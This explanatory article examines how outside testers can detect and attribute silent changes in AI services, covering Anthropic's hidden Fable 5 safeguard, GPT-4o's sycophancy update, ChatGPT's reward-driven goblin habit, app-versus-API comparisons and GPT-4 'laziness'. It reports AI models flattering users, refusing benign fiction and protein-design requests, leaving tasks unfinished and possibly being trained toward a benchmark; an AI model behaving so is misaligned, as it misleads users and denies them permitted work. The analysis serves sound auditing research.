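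Anthropic had described the policy in a paragraph of the system card, so nobody needed a test to discover it. Researchers were protesting about the paragraph within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". On 10 June Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would get a refusal with a stated reason.

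*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one, according to the company, can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. Somebody who wants to get past a filter sends slightly different prompts and watches which ones succeed, and a tester maps the filter's limits in roughly the same way. Hiding the filter's effect therefore obstructs both of them.

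A tester who gave Fable 5 the same prompts about training language models on 9 June and two weeks later would probably have recorded more refusals the second time. Anthropic had warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. The increase would have looked like a new restriction, but a restriction that couldn't show up in the refusal count was already in place during the first round.

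Monitoring could not have revealed the original safeguard, because it was in place from Fable 5's first day and there were no earlier answers to compare against. Matched tasks, like those OpenAI later used on Astra, would have been a better method. A tester could describe the same programming job once as part of a system for training a language model and once as part of a weather forecast.

Even an announced filter can distort a test of ability. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners without some of the filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, according to the system card. In 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's runs, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 took over. A tester who saved only the scores might have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at programming.

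### A training change at OpenAI

GPT-4o's weights themselves had changed. Between May 2024 and spring 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints before OpenAI published its first statement on 29 April.

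In that statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It explained the training in more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, several *reward signals* rate the model's responses, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how a new signal can tip the balance. A user presents a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the signal based on users' thumbs gives them 0.4 and 0.9. These are the combined ratings:

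| Weight of the thumbs signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

At 20 per cent, training still favours frankness. At 30 per cent, it begins to favour flattery.

In its "early assessment", OpenAI attributes the problem to the update's combined changes, not to this signal alone. The changes included new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI therefore identifies training as the cause but doesn't isolate one part of it.

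OpenAI's checks before the release included no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the new model did well in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The trial was a weak check because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that training had just rewarded, and a model trained to win approval would be expected to do well on it.

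Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the earlier model, a process that took about a day. A tester who ran her prompts on Saturday and again early on Monday would have found an improvement caused by the system prompt. She could easily have inferred that the system prompt had caused the problem too.

Another effect of training lasted much longer. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that OpenAI found use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* adds that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5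 per cent of the responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal from training. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. The company could only add an instruction in Codex, its programming tool, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures. Counting words in stored answers to identical prompts could have detected the habit in successive versions, if someone had thought to count the word "goblin" or had compared the frequencies of all words.

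### Which tests would have caught the changes

The times in this table run from the start of each change to the developer's full explanation. Nobody ran these tests, so the last column is a judgement based on the causes the developers reported.

| Change | Layer | Who noticed | Time | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting of Sonnet 4 | Router | Users | 43 days | Thousands of API runs close to the peak |
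| Stray characters | Server settings | Users and Anthropic | 23 days | Search for foreign scripts in stored answers |
| Loss of the likeliest word | Sampling software | Anthropic; users of Opus 3 | 22 days | Many runs of prompts with one obvious answer |
| Lower reasoning effort | Default setting in Claude Code | Users, after an announcement | 50 days | The same tasks in Claude Code, with the amount of reasoning recorded |
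| Discarded reasoning | Harness | Users | 28 days | A long session with a break of over an hour |
| Length limit | System prompt | Users; Anthropic measured the loss | 7 days | Thousands of programming tasks in Claude Code |
| Weakened answers from Fable 5 | Safeguard | Readers of the system card | Disclosed at release | Matched tasks with different apparent purposes |
| Flattery from GPT-4o | Weights | Users and OpenAI | 8 days | Bad plans put to ChatGPT, with a judge rating the agreement |

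A tester who monitored the API with single prompts in fresh conversations would have missed all three changes to Claude Code. With a pinned version, the tester would also have missed the GPT-4o update. Even someone testing in Claude Code would have found the discarded reasoning only by pausing for an hour and then asking about an earlier decision.

Some of the changes also lasted only a few days. The length limit was in place for four days, so a test run once every two weeks had about a 29 per cent chance (4/14) of coinciding with it. The flattering GPT-4o was in full use for a similar time. Frequent small tests would have been more likely to catch these changes than AI Watchman's ten-day rounds. However, a few prompts a day could have detected the flattery much more easily than a 3 per cent loss in programming performance.

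In most of these cases, testers would have needed to know what to look for. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't include the right kind of interrupted session. A comparison of general features, such as the length and positive tone that Dima and colleagues measured, might have alerted testers to a problem with GPT-4o even if nobody had thought to check for flattery.

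### Why the answer key is incomplete

The developers wrote these reports about themselves, and outsiders can't check most of the figures, such as how many requests Anthropic's router misdirected. Companies also choose how to describe what they did. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", in a report that describes deliberately accepting slightly worse results to get them faster. Less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to make certain answers worse. The April sentence was about the general quality of the service, and Anthropic may not have meant it to cover safeguards, but a user reading it could not have known about that exception.

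The table lists only disclosed cases, most of which became public because many people complained. A change that affects few users, or that nobody can see in a single answer, is much less likely to lead to a report. Ordinary policy changes are also missing because they don't count as incidents. No developer's report explains the rises in refusals on Israel and abortion that Dai and colleagues recorded, so possible explanations for those two cases can't be checked against one. The table can't show how often services change or which layer changes most often.

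In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. He attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

One user, johnzfitch, says the investigation missed a fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that runs whenever Codex starts introduced the fault on 1 October, and OpenAI fixed it in January 2026, after johnzfitch reported the cause with benchmarks. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish how many of the complaints came from that fault. But because OpenAI publishes Codex's code, an outsider could trace the problem to a particular change, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done with its router.

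## Telling training, filters and deployment apart from outside

Most services don't publish their code, so outsiders can study only prompts and answers. Their best option is to send the same prompts to the same model through two access paths. If the weights are the same on both, any difference in the answers that chance can't explain must come from something other than the weights.

### The same model in the app and through the API

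Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, used 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects. During one week in October 2025 they sent each statement once to Gemini 2.5 Flash and once to GPT-5, both through the web app and through the API. Judges then compared the two answers and decided which was more "moderated", a broad term that takes in warnings and deflections as well as refusals. These are the numbers of statements, out of 100, on which one path was more moderated than the other:

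| Judge | Gemini: app more | Gemini: API more | ChatGPT: app more | ChatGPT: API more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4o found some moderation in most answers, and found that the app moderated more than the API in 18 per cent of cases. The paper's abstract presents GPT-4o's figures as moderation rates, which wrongly suggests that the apps moderated 18 per cent of all statements.

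All three judges found more moderation in the apps than through the API, and Lipphardt and colleagues take this as confirmation that the apps are stricter. But by McNemar's test, $P$ is 0.12 for Gemini and 0.47 for ChatGPT using GPT-4o's counts, and the human counts are even weaker evidence of a difference. Only Claude's counts are significant, and on ChatGPT's answers Claude agreed with the humans about moderation for just 14 per cent of the statements. A fourth judge, a classifier that labels each answer separately, marked 86 per cent of ChatGPT's app answers as moderated and 26 per cent of its API answers. For Gemini, it marked fewer answers as moderated in the app (78 per cent) than through the API (89 per cent).

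The testers also introduced a difference between the two paths themselves, because they put a short instruction in the API's system prompt but had to put it in the user's message in the app. The firmest result is that ChatGPT's answers were twice as long in the app as through the API, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API. The paths do differ, but the study doesn't establish that one is stricter than the other.

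Wang, Baumann and colleagues controlled more of the conditions in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026 they put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each through the app and the API. They switched off memory and, where possible, tools. They opened a fresh browser for every question and submitted the question to the app and the API within seconds of each other. Accuracy was higher through the API for all seven systems, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 per cent through the API and 75 per cent in the app.

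Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the models, they added texts that circulate as the apps' system prompts. Repeated API runs then agreed with each other about as often as app runs did, so the system prompt may explain the app's greater inconsistency. But the average absolute gap in accuracy between app and API only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one case. The circulated texts may be out of date, and they couldn't verify that the app and the API used the same weights.

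Other comparisons also find gaps between the API and the app, but not always in the same direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o encouraged such ideas and flattered the user nearly twice as much through the API as in the app. GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and got less hostile answers through the API. No standard correction can therefore convert an API result into an app result.

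The clearest difference in refusals comes from Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina's *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026). They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about ethnic groups. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs in the web app but gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs through the API.

Temperature is unlikely to explain the difference, although the API runs used temperature zero and the app runs didn't. If the first word of a response determines whether the model refuses, a model that never refuses at temperature zero refuses less than half the time at its normal temperature, and the chance of 15 refusals in a row is below one in 32,000. The app's refusals objected to this particular statement, which looks more like the model responding to different instructions than like a filter's standard message. The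 app could also have been using a different version of the weights.

### Different countries, and a local copy

A tester can also keep the same access path and use a VPN to make her requests appear to come from another country. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues did this in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sending sensitive queries to eight hosted models from up to 12 countries. They report the most moderation in Russia, at 33.0 per cent against an average of 29.8 per cent. But OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, so the Russian figure covers only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. The Claude model had the highest overall moderation rate and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the mix of models could raise Russia's average even if no model treated Russian requests differently.

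Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50 per cent of answers to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, compared with about 35 per cent when they came from Germany and about 29 per cent when they came from Brazil. A model gets a user's location only if other software passes it on, so a real difference of this size would point to a filter, a regional server or added text. Each country's figure comes from about 20 statements in many translations, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. Half of the statements were drawn at random, so the countries may not all have received the same ones. The researchers didn't repeat any query.

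For an open model, a tester can remove the provider altogether. The same study ran DeepSeek V3 on the researchers' own server and through DeepSeek's API:

| | Local copy | API |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusals | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Evasions, warnings and partial answers | 23.2% | 26.8% |

The abstract and conclusion state that the local copy moderated more, but the results section reports the opposite, and its figures for Chinese religious topics (about 24 per cent locally, 41 per cent through the API) match the table. The researchers suggest that extra safety layers online explain the difference. A filter that blocks whole answers can't explain the overall gap, because it would have raised the first row of the table, which is slightly lower for the API. The cause could be hidden instructions or different default settings. The researchers also called the API through the alias "deepseek-chat",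 so the comparison is only valid if that name still pointed to the same release as the local copy.

### The signs of each cause

These studies compare access paths at roughly one date. In a repeated test, the tester watches how a change spreads across paths, prompts and runs:

| Cause | Expected sign | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A shift on every access path, including on related prompts | A filter in front of all the paths |
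| Filter | Stock wording, an error code or a sharp boundary between topics | A model trained to refuse in stock phrases |
| System prompt or harness | A change in the app only | Different weights behind the app's name |
| Routing or hardware | Faults in some runs and not in others | Ordinary random variation |
| The test itself | A frozen local model appears to change too | A fault in the local setup alone |

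Grok shows how an app-only change can mislead. When Scarso and colleagues tested the pseudo-scientific statement in late October 2025, Grok's web app gave it scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Two weeks later the app gave 70 to 75 every time, while the API average was 24.8 in both rounds. On 7 November Elon Musk had reposted a message citing sources at xAI, Grok's developer, about an update to the system prompts. This fits the third row of the table, and the researchers describe the change as a silent patch to the app.

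But later that month Grok 4 Fast, a different model, scored exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs. If xAI had started sending the app's users to Grok 4 Fast, the app's scores would have jumped to about 70 and become almost constant, which is what happened. So we can't tell from the scores whether xAI changed the system prompt or the model. Scarso and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what caused the change.

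A tester can look for a filter by changing a prompt in small steps. The chemistry teacher might first ask which cleaners are dangerous together, then name bleach and ammonia, and then name the gas. If one word always triggers the same refusal, regardless of the rest of the sentence, a simple filter is a good explanation. But modern filters are often models themselves and take context into account, so refusals that set in gradually don't rule out a filter.

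Response time can be a misleading sign of filtering because shorter answers also take less time to generate. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, moderated answers took a median of 3.3 seconds and others 6.0, which the researchers read as a sign of early filtering. But the moderated answers were also much shorter, with a median of 398 characters against 906, and took slightly longer per character (about 8 milliseconds against 7). The difference in length is therefore enough to explain the difference in time. The time until the first word appears would be a better measure, because a filter that blocks the prompt can return a reply without running the model.

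Intermittent refusals are easily mistaken for a fault. GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the pseudo-scientific statement in 6 of 20 API runs, even at temperature zero, and gave scores averaging 17.5 in the others. Changing batch sizes and near-ties between words can produce this pattern on servers that are working normally. The order of the runs helps to distinguish this normal variation from a temporary change at the provider. Six refusals scattered at random among 20 runs would all be consecutive only about once in 2,600 times, so an unbroken series would suggest a temporary change.

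### A frozen local model as a control

A tester can check her own test setup by including a model that stays the same. She downloads an open model and keeps its weights, software and settings fixed. At every date she sends it the same prompts she sends the commercial service, using the same scripts and judge. If its measured refusal rate changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

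Suppose the service's refusal rate rises from 10 to 16 per cent between March and June, and the local model's rises from 9 to 13. The local model's weights have not changed, so its 4-point rise must come from the test. A new version of the judge may count more warnings as refusals, or a script may now cut off long answers. If the fault affects both models' answers equally, the best estimate of the service's own rise is 2 points. The effect may be unequal, because a judge that counts more warnings as refusals will make more errors on a model that often gives warnings than on one that rarely does.

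Configuring the local model to produce identical text each time helps to locate faults. If the text changes, the fault is in the prompts, the scripts or the local software. If only the labels change, the fault is in the judge. Relabelling old answers also reveals a changed judge, but it can't reveal a damaged prompt file or a new limit on the length of answers.

The control is particularly useful when several parts of a test can change. Kirgis and colleagues report that one API endpoint completely reversed its behaviour within two months. The endpoints they tested have names ending in "latest", so OpenAI may have changed the model. But another hosted model, Kimi K2, played the user in their conversations, and a change in Kimi K2 could also have caused the reversal. A tester who runs the simulated user locally can rule that out. She can then replace the chatbot with a second frozen model and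 check whether the graders still give it the same marks.

A local control doesn't use the provider's network or software, so it will miss faults that arise there, such as an update to the provider's client library that leaves out part of the prompt.

### Difference-in-differences

Where a tester has results from both the app and the API, she can use the API to estimate what would have happened in the app without a change to the app itself. Economists use this method, *difference-in-differences*, to study new laws by comparing a region that passed one with a region that didn't. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows:

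| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| API | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

The estimate for the app layer is

$$(22-10)-(10-8)=10\text{ points}$$

The other 2 points are common to both paths. To see what they could contain, let $w$ be the effect of new weights, $f$ that of a filter on both paths, $e$ that of a fault in the test, and $s$ that of everything specific to the app. If the effects simply add up,

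$$\Delta_{\text{app}}=w+f+e+s=12,\qquad \Delta_{\text{API}}=w+f+e=2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $s=10$. Testing a frozen local model gives $e$. The tester then knows the sum of $w$ and $f$, but not their separate values. A sum of 2 could mean that the weights added 2 points and the filter none, or that new weights removed 3 points and a new filter added 5. If the model is open, a tester can measure $w$ directly by running the old and new releases on her own computer, but she can't do this with a closed model.

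The difference-in-differences estimate is also less precise than the app's rise alone. With 200 separate prompts at each date on each path, its 95 per cent margin is about 9 points either way, compared with about 7 for the app's rise. An estimate of 10 points would then have a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 19. Using the same prompts throughout and calculating the differences prompt by prompt usually narrows the margin.

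The method works only if, without a change specific to the app, refusals would have risen by the same number of percentage points in the app and the API. The API must therefore receive the same new weights and filters as the app. If the tester uses a pinned version through the API while the provider moves the app to a new model, the calculation wrongly attributes the whole effect of the new weights to the app layer.

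Subtracting the API's change from the app's can mislead even when both get the same new weights. Suppose the app's system prompt has always included an instruction to be careful with medical questions, which the old model mostly ignored. The new model follows instructions more closely. Refusals rise by 12 points in the app and 2 in the API, so the subtraction attributes 10 points to the app layer although nobody has changed it.

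Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, give real figures with a similar pattern. They put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each in ChatGPT and through the API, and counted answers that invited the user to continue, for instance by asking for more details:

| | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.0% | 67.3% | −30.7 points |
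| API | 70.7% | 98.7% | +28.0 points |

If these were two rounds of monitoring, difference-in-differences would attribute a fall of 58.7 points to the app layer. But the tester would know for certain only that the model and its reasoning and search settings had changed, since the researchers switched on reasoning and search for GPT-5.4 on both paths. Results on the two paths moved in opposite directions, so the API is a poor guide to how the app's results would have changed without a change to the app layer. Pu and colleagues conclude that the effect of the access path varies between model versions.

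A tester can look for this problem in advance by collecting several rounds of results before any change. If results from the app and the API have risen and fallen together for months, the assumption is more plausible, but it can still be wrong at the next release, when she most needs it to hold.

### Causes that outsiders can't separate

More prompts make these estimates more precise, but they don't always show which layer produced a refusal. A developer can train a model to decline in one fixed sentence, and a filter can use a model to write a polite, individual refusal, so the wording is weak evidence of the source. The API may also have its own filters, which is why RefusalBench attributes its results to the access path and not to Claude's weights.

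Developers also tend to change several layers at once, often releasing a new model with new safeguards and a new system prompt. For example, Anthropic introduced a length limit in Claude Code on the day it released Opus 4.7. Sampling more often doesn't help a tester separate changes that take effect at the same moment.

Changes to a model and to its app, even on different dates, are hard to tell apart if the tester skips a combination of the two. Scarso and colleagues write that Claude's refusal to rate the statement "eroded" in later versions. They tested Opus 4.5 only through the API, where it did not refuse, but neither had Opus 4.1. In the web app, Opus 4.1 refused in November and Opus 4.6 gave a score in February 2026. The new weights may explain the difference, or Anthropic may have changed the app in between. Testing Opus 4.1 in the app again in February, if it was still available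 there, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that audits usually examine either the model alone or the finished product as a black box, and overlook the components in between. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their failed attempt to reproduce the apps. They write that researchers can't determine whether a shift comes from new weights, new instructions, other components or a combination unless they can intervene in individual layers.

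### What a provider's records could settle

Providers already supply some of the missing evidence, mostly to API customers:

| Evidence | What it would settle | What providers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Whether the weights changed | OpenAI and Anthropic offer them in their APIs, but app names can move |
| Filter flags | Whether a filter stopped this answer | Anthropic's API labels such stops, and DeepSeek's returns an error code |
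| Name of the answering model | Whether a router or fallback stepped in | Anthropic's API gives it after a fallback, and ChatGPT gives it when asked |
| System prompts | Whether the app's instructions changed | Anthropic publishes them for its apps |
| Change logs | Which layer changed, and when | OpenAI and DeepSeek list model changes, but not every change around the model |

A flag is strong evidence that a safeguard acted, but its absence proves less because a safeguard can weaken an answer without stopping it, as the first version of Fable 5's did.

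Change logs are similarly limited, because they may not record changes to filters or system prompts. Pu and colleagues collected most of their answers in April 2026 and those from ChatGPT's health feature in August. To justify comparing them, they note that OpenAI's release notes list no update to GPT-5.3 Instant in between. That is a sensible check on the model, but it doesn't rule out a new filter threshold or a revised system prompt. Attaching a version number for each layer to every response would be more useful than keeping a longer log.

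The most direct evidence would come from running old and new layers in every combination. In this invented example, a provider has changed both the weights and the filter, and refusals have risen from 10 to 22 per cent:

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 10% | 18% |
| **New weights** | 12% | 22% |

The new weights alone add 2 points and the new filter alone adds 8. The remaining 2 points appear only when both are new, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers that trigger the filter more often. An outsider sees only the 10 and the 22, which are consistent with many other pairs of numbers in the other two cells.

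Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of health chatbots to give researchers API access to the system that consumers use. That would make large tests of the app possible, but researchers couldn't fill in the table unless they could also choose the layers. DeepSeek's new safety switch allows a small part of this. Testers can send the same prompts with the filter on and off to measure its effect on any one day, but they still can't run June's model behind March's filter.

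## What a user's own rerun of a prompt can show

In July 2026 a columnist asked Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religions. Claude refused, and kept refusing each time the columnist explained that the story was fiction. The columnist then sent the same prompts to the same model in a new conversation, and Claude ran through the scenario without objecting, according to Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026).

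The second attempt shows that no fixed rule blocked the story, since Sonnet 5 could either refuse these prompts or comply. Two attempts give almost no information about how often the model refuses, because one refusal in two is compatible with any refusal rate from about 1 to 99 per cent. They also can't support the column's larger complaint that Claude had become stricter over several weeks, because the writer hadn't run this prompt earlier.

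The repeated refusals in the first conversation add little evidence. When the writer explained the story again, the model's input already contained a refusal and an argument, whereas in the second conversation it contained the model's own cooperative replies. A chance difference near the start can therefore determine how a whole conversation goes, even if the user types the same things.

The column also gives rough counts. At first, every other conversation seemed to meet resistance. Later, the writer spent a weekend deliberately provoking Claude and met real resistance in only one of about six chats. If the true rate were still one in two, six chats would produce at most one case about 11 per cent of the time, so the counts don't show whether anything had improved.

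The writer suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government after a dispute over Claude Fable 5. The only evidence is that the refusals seemed to start around the same time. The writer also had hardly any trouble with Opus 4.7, which refused three-quarters of the benign protein-design requests in RefusalBench. Both observations can be correct, because a novelist and a biochemist send very different prompts.

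### Ten thousand users and an unchanged model

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 5 per cent of the time, and 10,000 people each send it once in March and once in June. Nothing about the system changes. On average, they get these results:

| | Answered in June | Refused in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered in March** | 9,025 | 475 |
| **Refused in March** | 475 | 25 |

The 475 people in the top right corner have seen the model refuse something it used to do. Another 475 have seen the reverse, but they got what they wanted in June and have less reason to write about it. If one in five of the first group posts a complaint and one in fifty of the second posts praise, a forum will have 95 reports of a stricter model and about 10 of a more relaxed one. Together, these reports give a false picture of how the model changed, even if each one is accurate.

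Someone who regularly uses 40 prompts of this kind will find that in June the model refuses about two that it answered in March. She will probably remember those two better than the other 38.

Rerunning the prompt removes most of these false alarms. Of the 475 disappointed users, about 24 would get another refusal on the next attempt, and only about one would get two more. Rerunning helps much less with borderline prompts. If the model refuses half the time, 2,500 people would see an answer followed by a refusal, and 625 of them would then get two more refusals.

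### Memory, trial versions and expectations

A user who reruns a prompt from memory may change it without noticing. "Which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed?" and "How do I make poisonous gas from household cleaners?" are requests for the same facts, but the second sounds as if the user intends to make the gas. The chemistry teacher avoided this problem by pasting the same sentence.

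Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages but not necessarily the facts the app has stored about the user. If the app can search old chats, it may even retrieve the one in which the user argued about the first refusal. So when two people with different histories send the same prompt, the model may receive different input.

Two people who run the same prompt on the same day may also be using different models. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. In a December 2023 post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), OpenAI said it runs such tests online when it releases a new model. A friend's different answer therefore doesn't necessarily disprove a user's own result.

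Routing causes the same problem. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, users shared a letter-counting question about the word "blueberry" and got inconsistent results. minimaxir (2025) attributes this to GPT-5's router, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said was broken at the time. The users were testing a changing mixture of models, some of which they wouldn't have got if the router had been working.

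Users' expectations can change too. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that heavy users might perceive a decline in a model that was improving, according to Digital Trends. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company facing complaints, which could use it to dismiss any of them. People also move on to harder tasks as they get used to a tool, and then fail more often with the same model. Saved answers are the best check, because a user can compare an old answer with a new one. However, most people save only problems, such as refusals, and not the ordinary answers that came before them.

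### The winter of 2023

Late in 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", leaving code unfinished or telling people to do the work themselves. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, tested this by repeating a series of data analyses he had done earlier. He found that GPT-4 could still identify what to do but repeatedly left the work to him, though he called the test anecdotal.

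On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had heard the complaints but had not updated the model since 11 November. It said model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. It added in a second post that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. By that account, people complaining in December could have been right about a change from early November, even without a more recent update.

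OpenAI also said a new version could unintentionally be worse in some respects, because training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in writing style and in how often they refuse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.

One person who replied to OpenAI's first post wondered if a model that imitates people might get less useful in winter, as people do. Three days later the developer Rob Lynch tested this idea, in a post reproduced by Willison (2023). He gave GPT-4 Turbo one programming task through the API, with a system prompt that gave the date as either May or December, and collected 477 responses for each month. The December responses averaged 4,086 characters, about 5 per cent fewer than the May average of 4,298 ($P$ < 0.0000003).

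Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, soon reported that he couldn't reproduce the difference with statistical significance. A failed replication is weak evidence if it used too few responses. The standard deviation of response length, estimated from Lynch's figures, was about 630 characters, so a replication would need around 140 responses per month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 80 per month, it would miss a real difference of this size more than 40 per cent of the time.

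Even if Lynch's result is correct, it is weak evidence for the winter theory. He compared only two months. Any change to a system prompt can alter the length of the answers, so he would have needed to test the other ten months and find that answers were distinctly shorter in winter. He also used a single task, and a shorter program is not necessarily unfinished.

The difference is also too small to explain the complaints. Response lengths varied so much that a randomly chosen December response would be shorter than a randomly chosen May response only about 59 times in 100. A user would not have noticed that in daily work. Some people had also been complaining since the summer, and a December date presumably could not have caused those complaints.

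In his experiment, Lynch changed the date in the prompt and ran both conditions at about the same time. This is a good way to measure the effect of the stated date, but it wasn't a repeated test either, so it can't show whether GPT-4 did less in December than it had in May.

In January 2024 OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). In February Altman wrote that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, 2024). OpenAI evidently accepted that the model left some tasks unfinished. But its announcement gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether the problem had become more common or people had only begun to notice it.

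### Pelicans on bicycles

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, has run the best-known informal series since October 2024. He sends new models the request "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a model that only writes text can produce one. Willison has filed 163 posts in the series.

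Because Willison has kept the prompt and the pictures, anyone can compare drawings from different years without relying on memory. The early ones were junk, as he says himself. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was drawing pelicans that a publisher could have used. Chance may explain why one drawing is better than another, but not an improvement across dozens of models from many companies.

For a long time, the more useful models also drew better pelicans. That changed in April 2026, when a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on Willison's laptop drew a better one than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7. Willison very much doubts that the Qwen model is more useful overall (*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, 2026). He had always meant the benchmark as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models.

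Comparing two models takes more than one drawing from each. Suppose one model gets the bicycle frame right 70 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With one drawing each, only the better model gets it right 42 per cent of the time, only the worse one does 12 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 46 per cent both succeed or both fail. Willison gave Opus 4.7 a second attempt with more reasoning, and it got the frame wrong in a different way. Even a model that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row in one case out of four.

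Qwen's drawings vary as well. A user on Hacker News (2026) ran the same Qwen model and got a picture with a different background. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, September 2026) shows pelicans drawn by GPT-6 Astra and three GPT-5.6 models at several levels of reasoning effort. A grid like this can reveal large differences in cost and style. But if each square holds only one drawing, a reader can't tell whether a slightly better pelican is due to more reasoning or to luck.

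Another problem is that the test is famous enough for developers to know about it, so they could train their models on this one request. Willison spotted a pelican on a bicycle in OpenAI's video introducing Astra to developers. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argues that a company that trained for the test would get caught as soon as he asked for other animals on other vehicles. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who denies that the company optimises for SVG art. In April 2026, when the Qwen result made him slightly suspicious, he asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle. Qwen won again, which counts against special training on pelicans.

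Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, turned this spot check into an experiment. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, making 1,008 pictures. Another model scored each picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they went together. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

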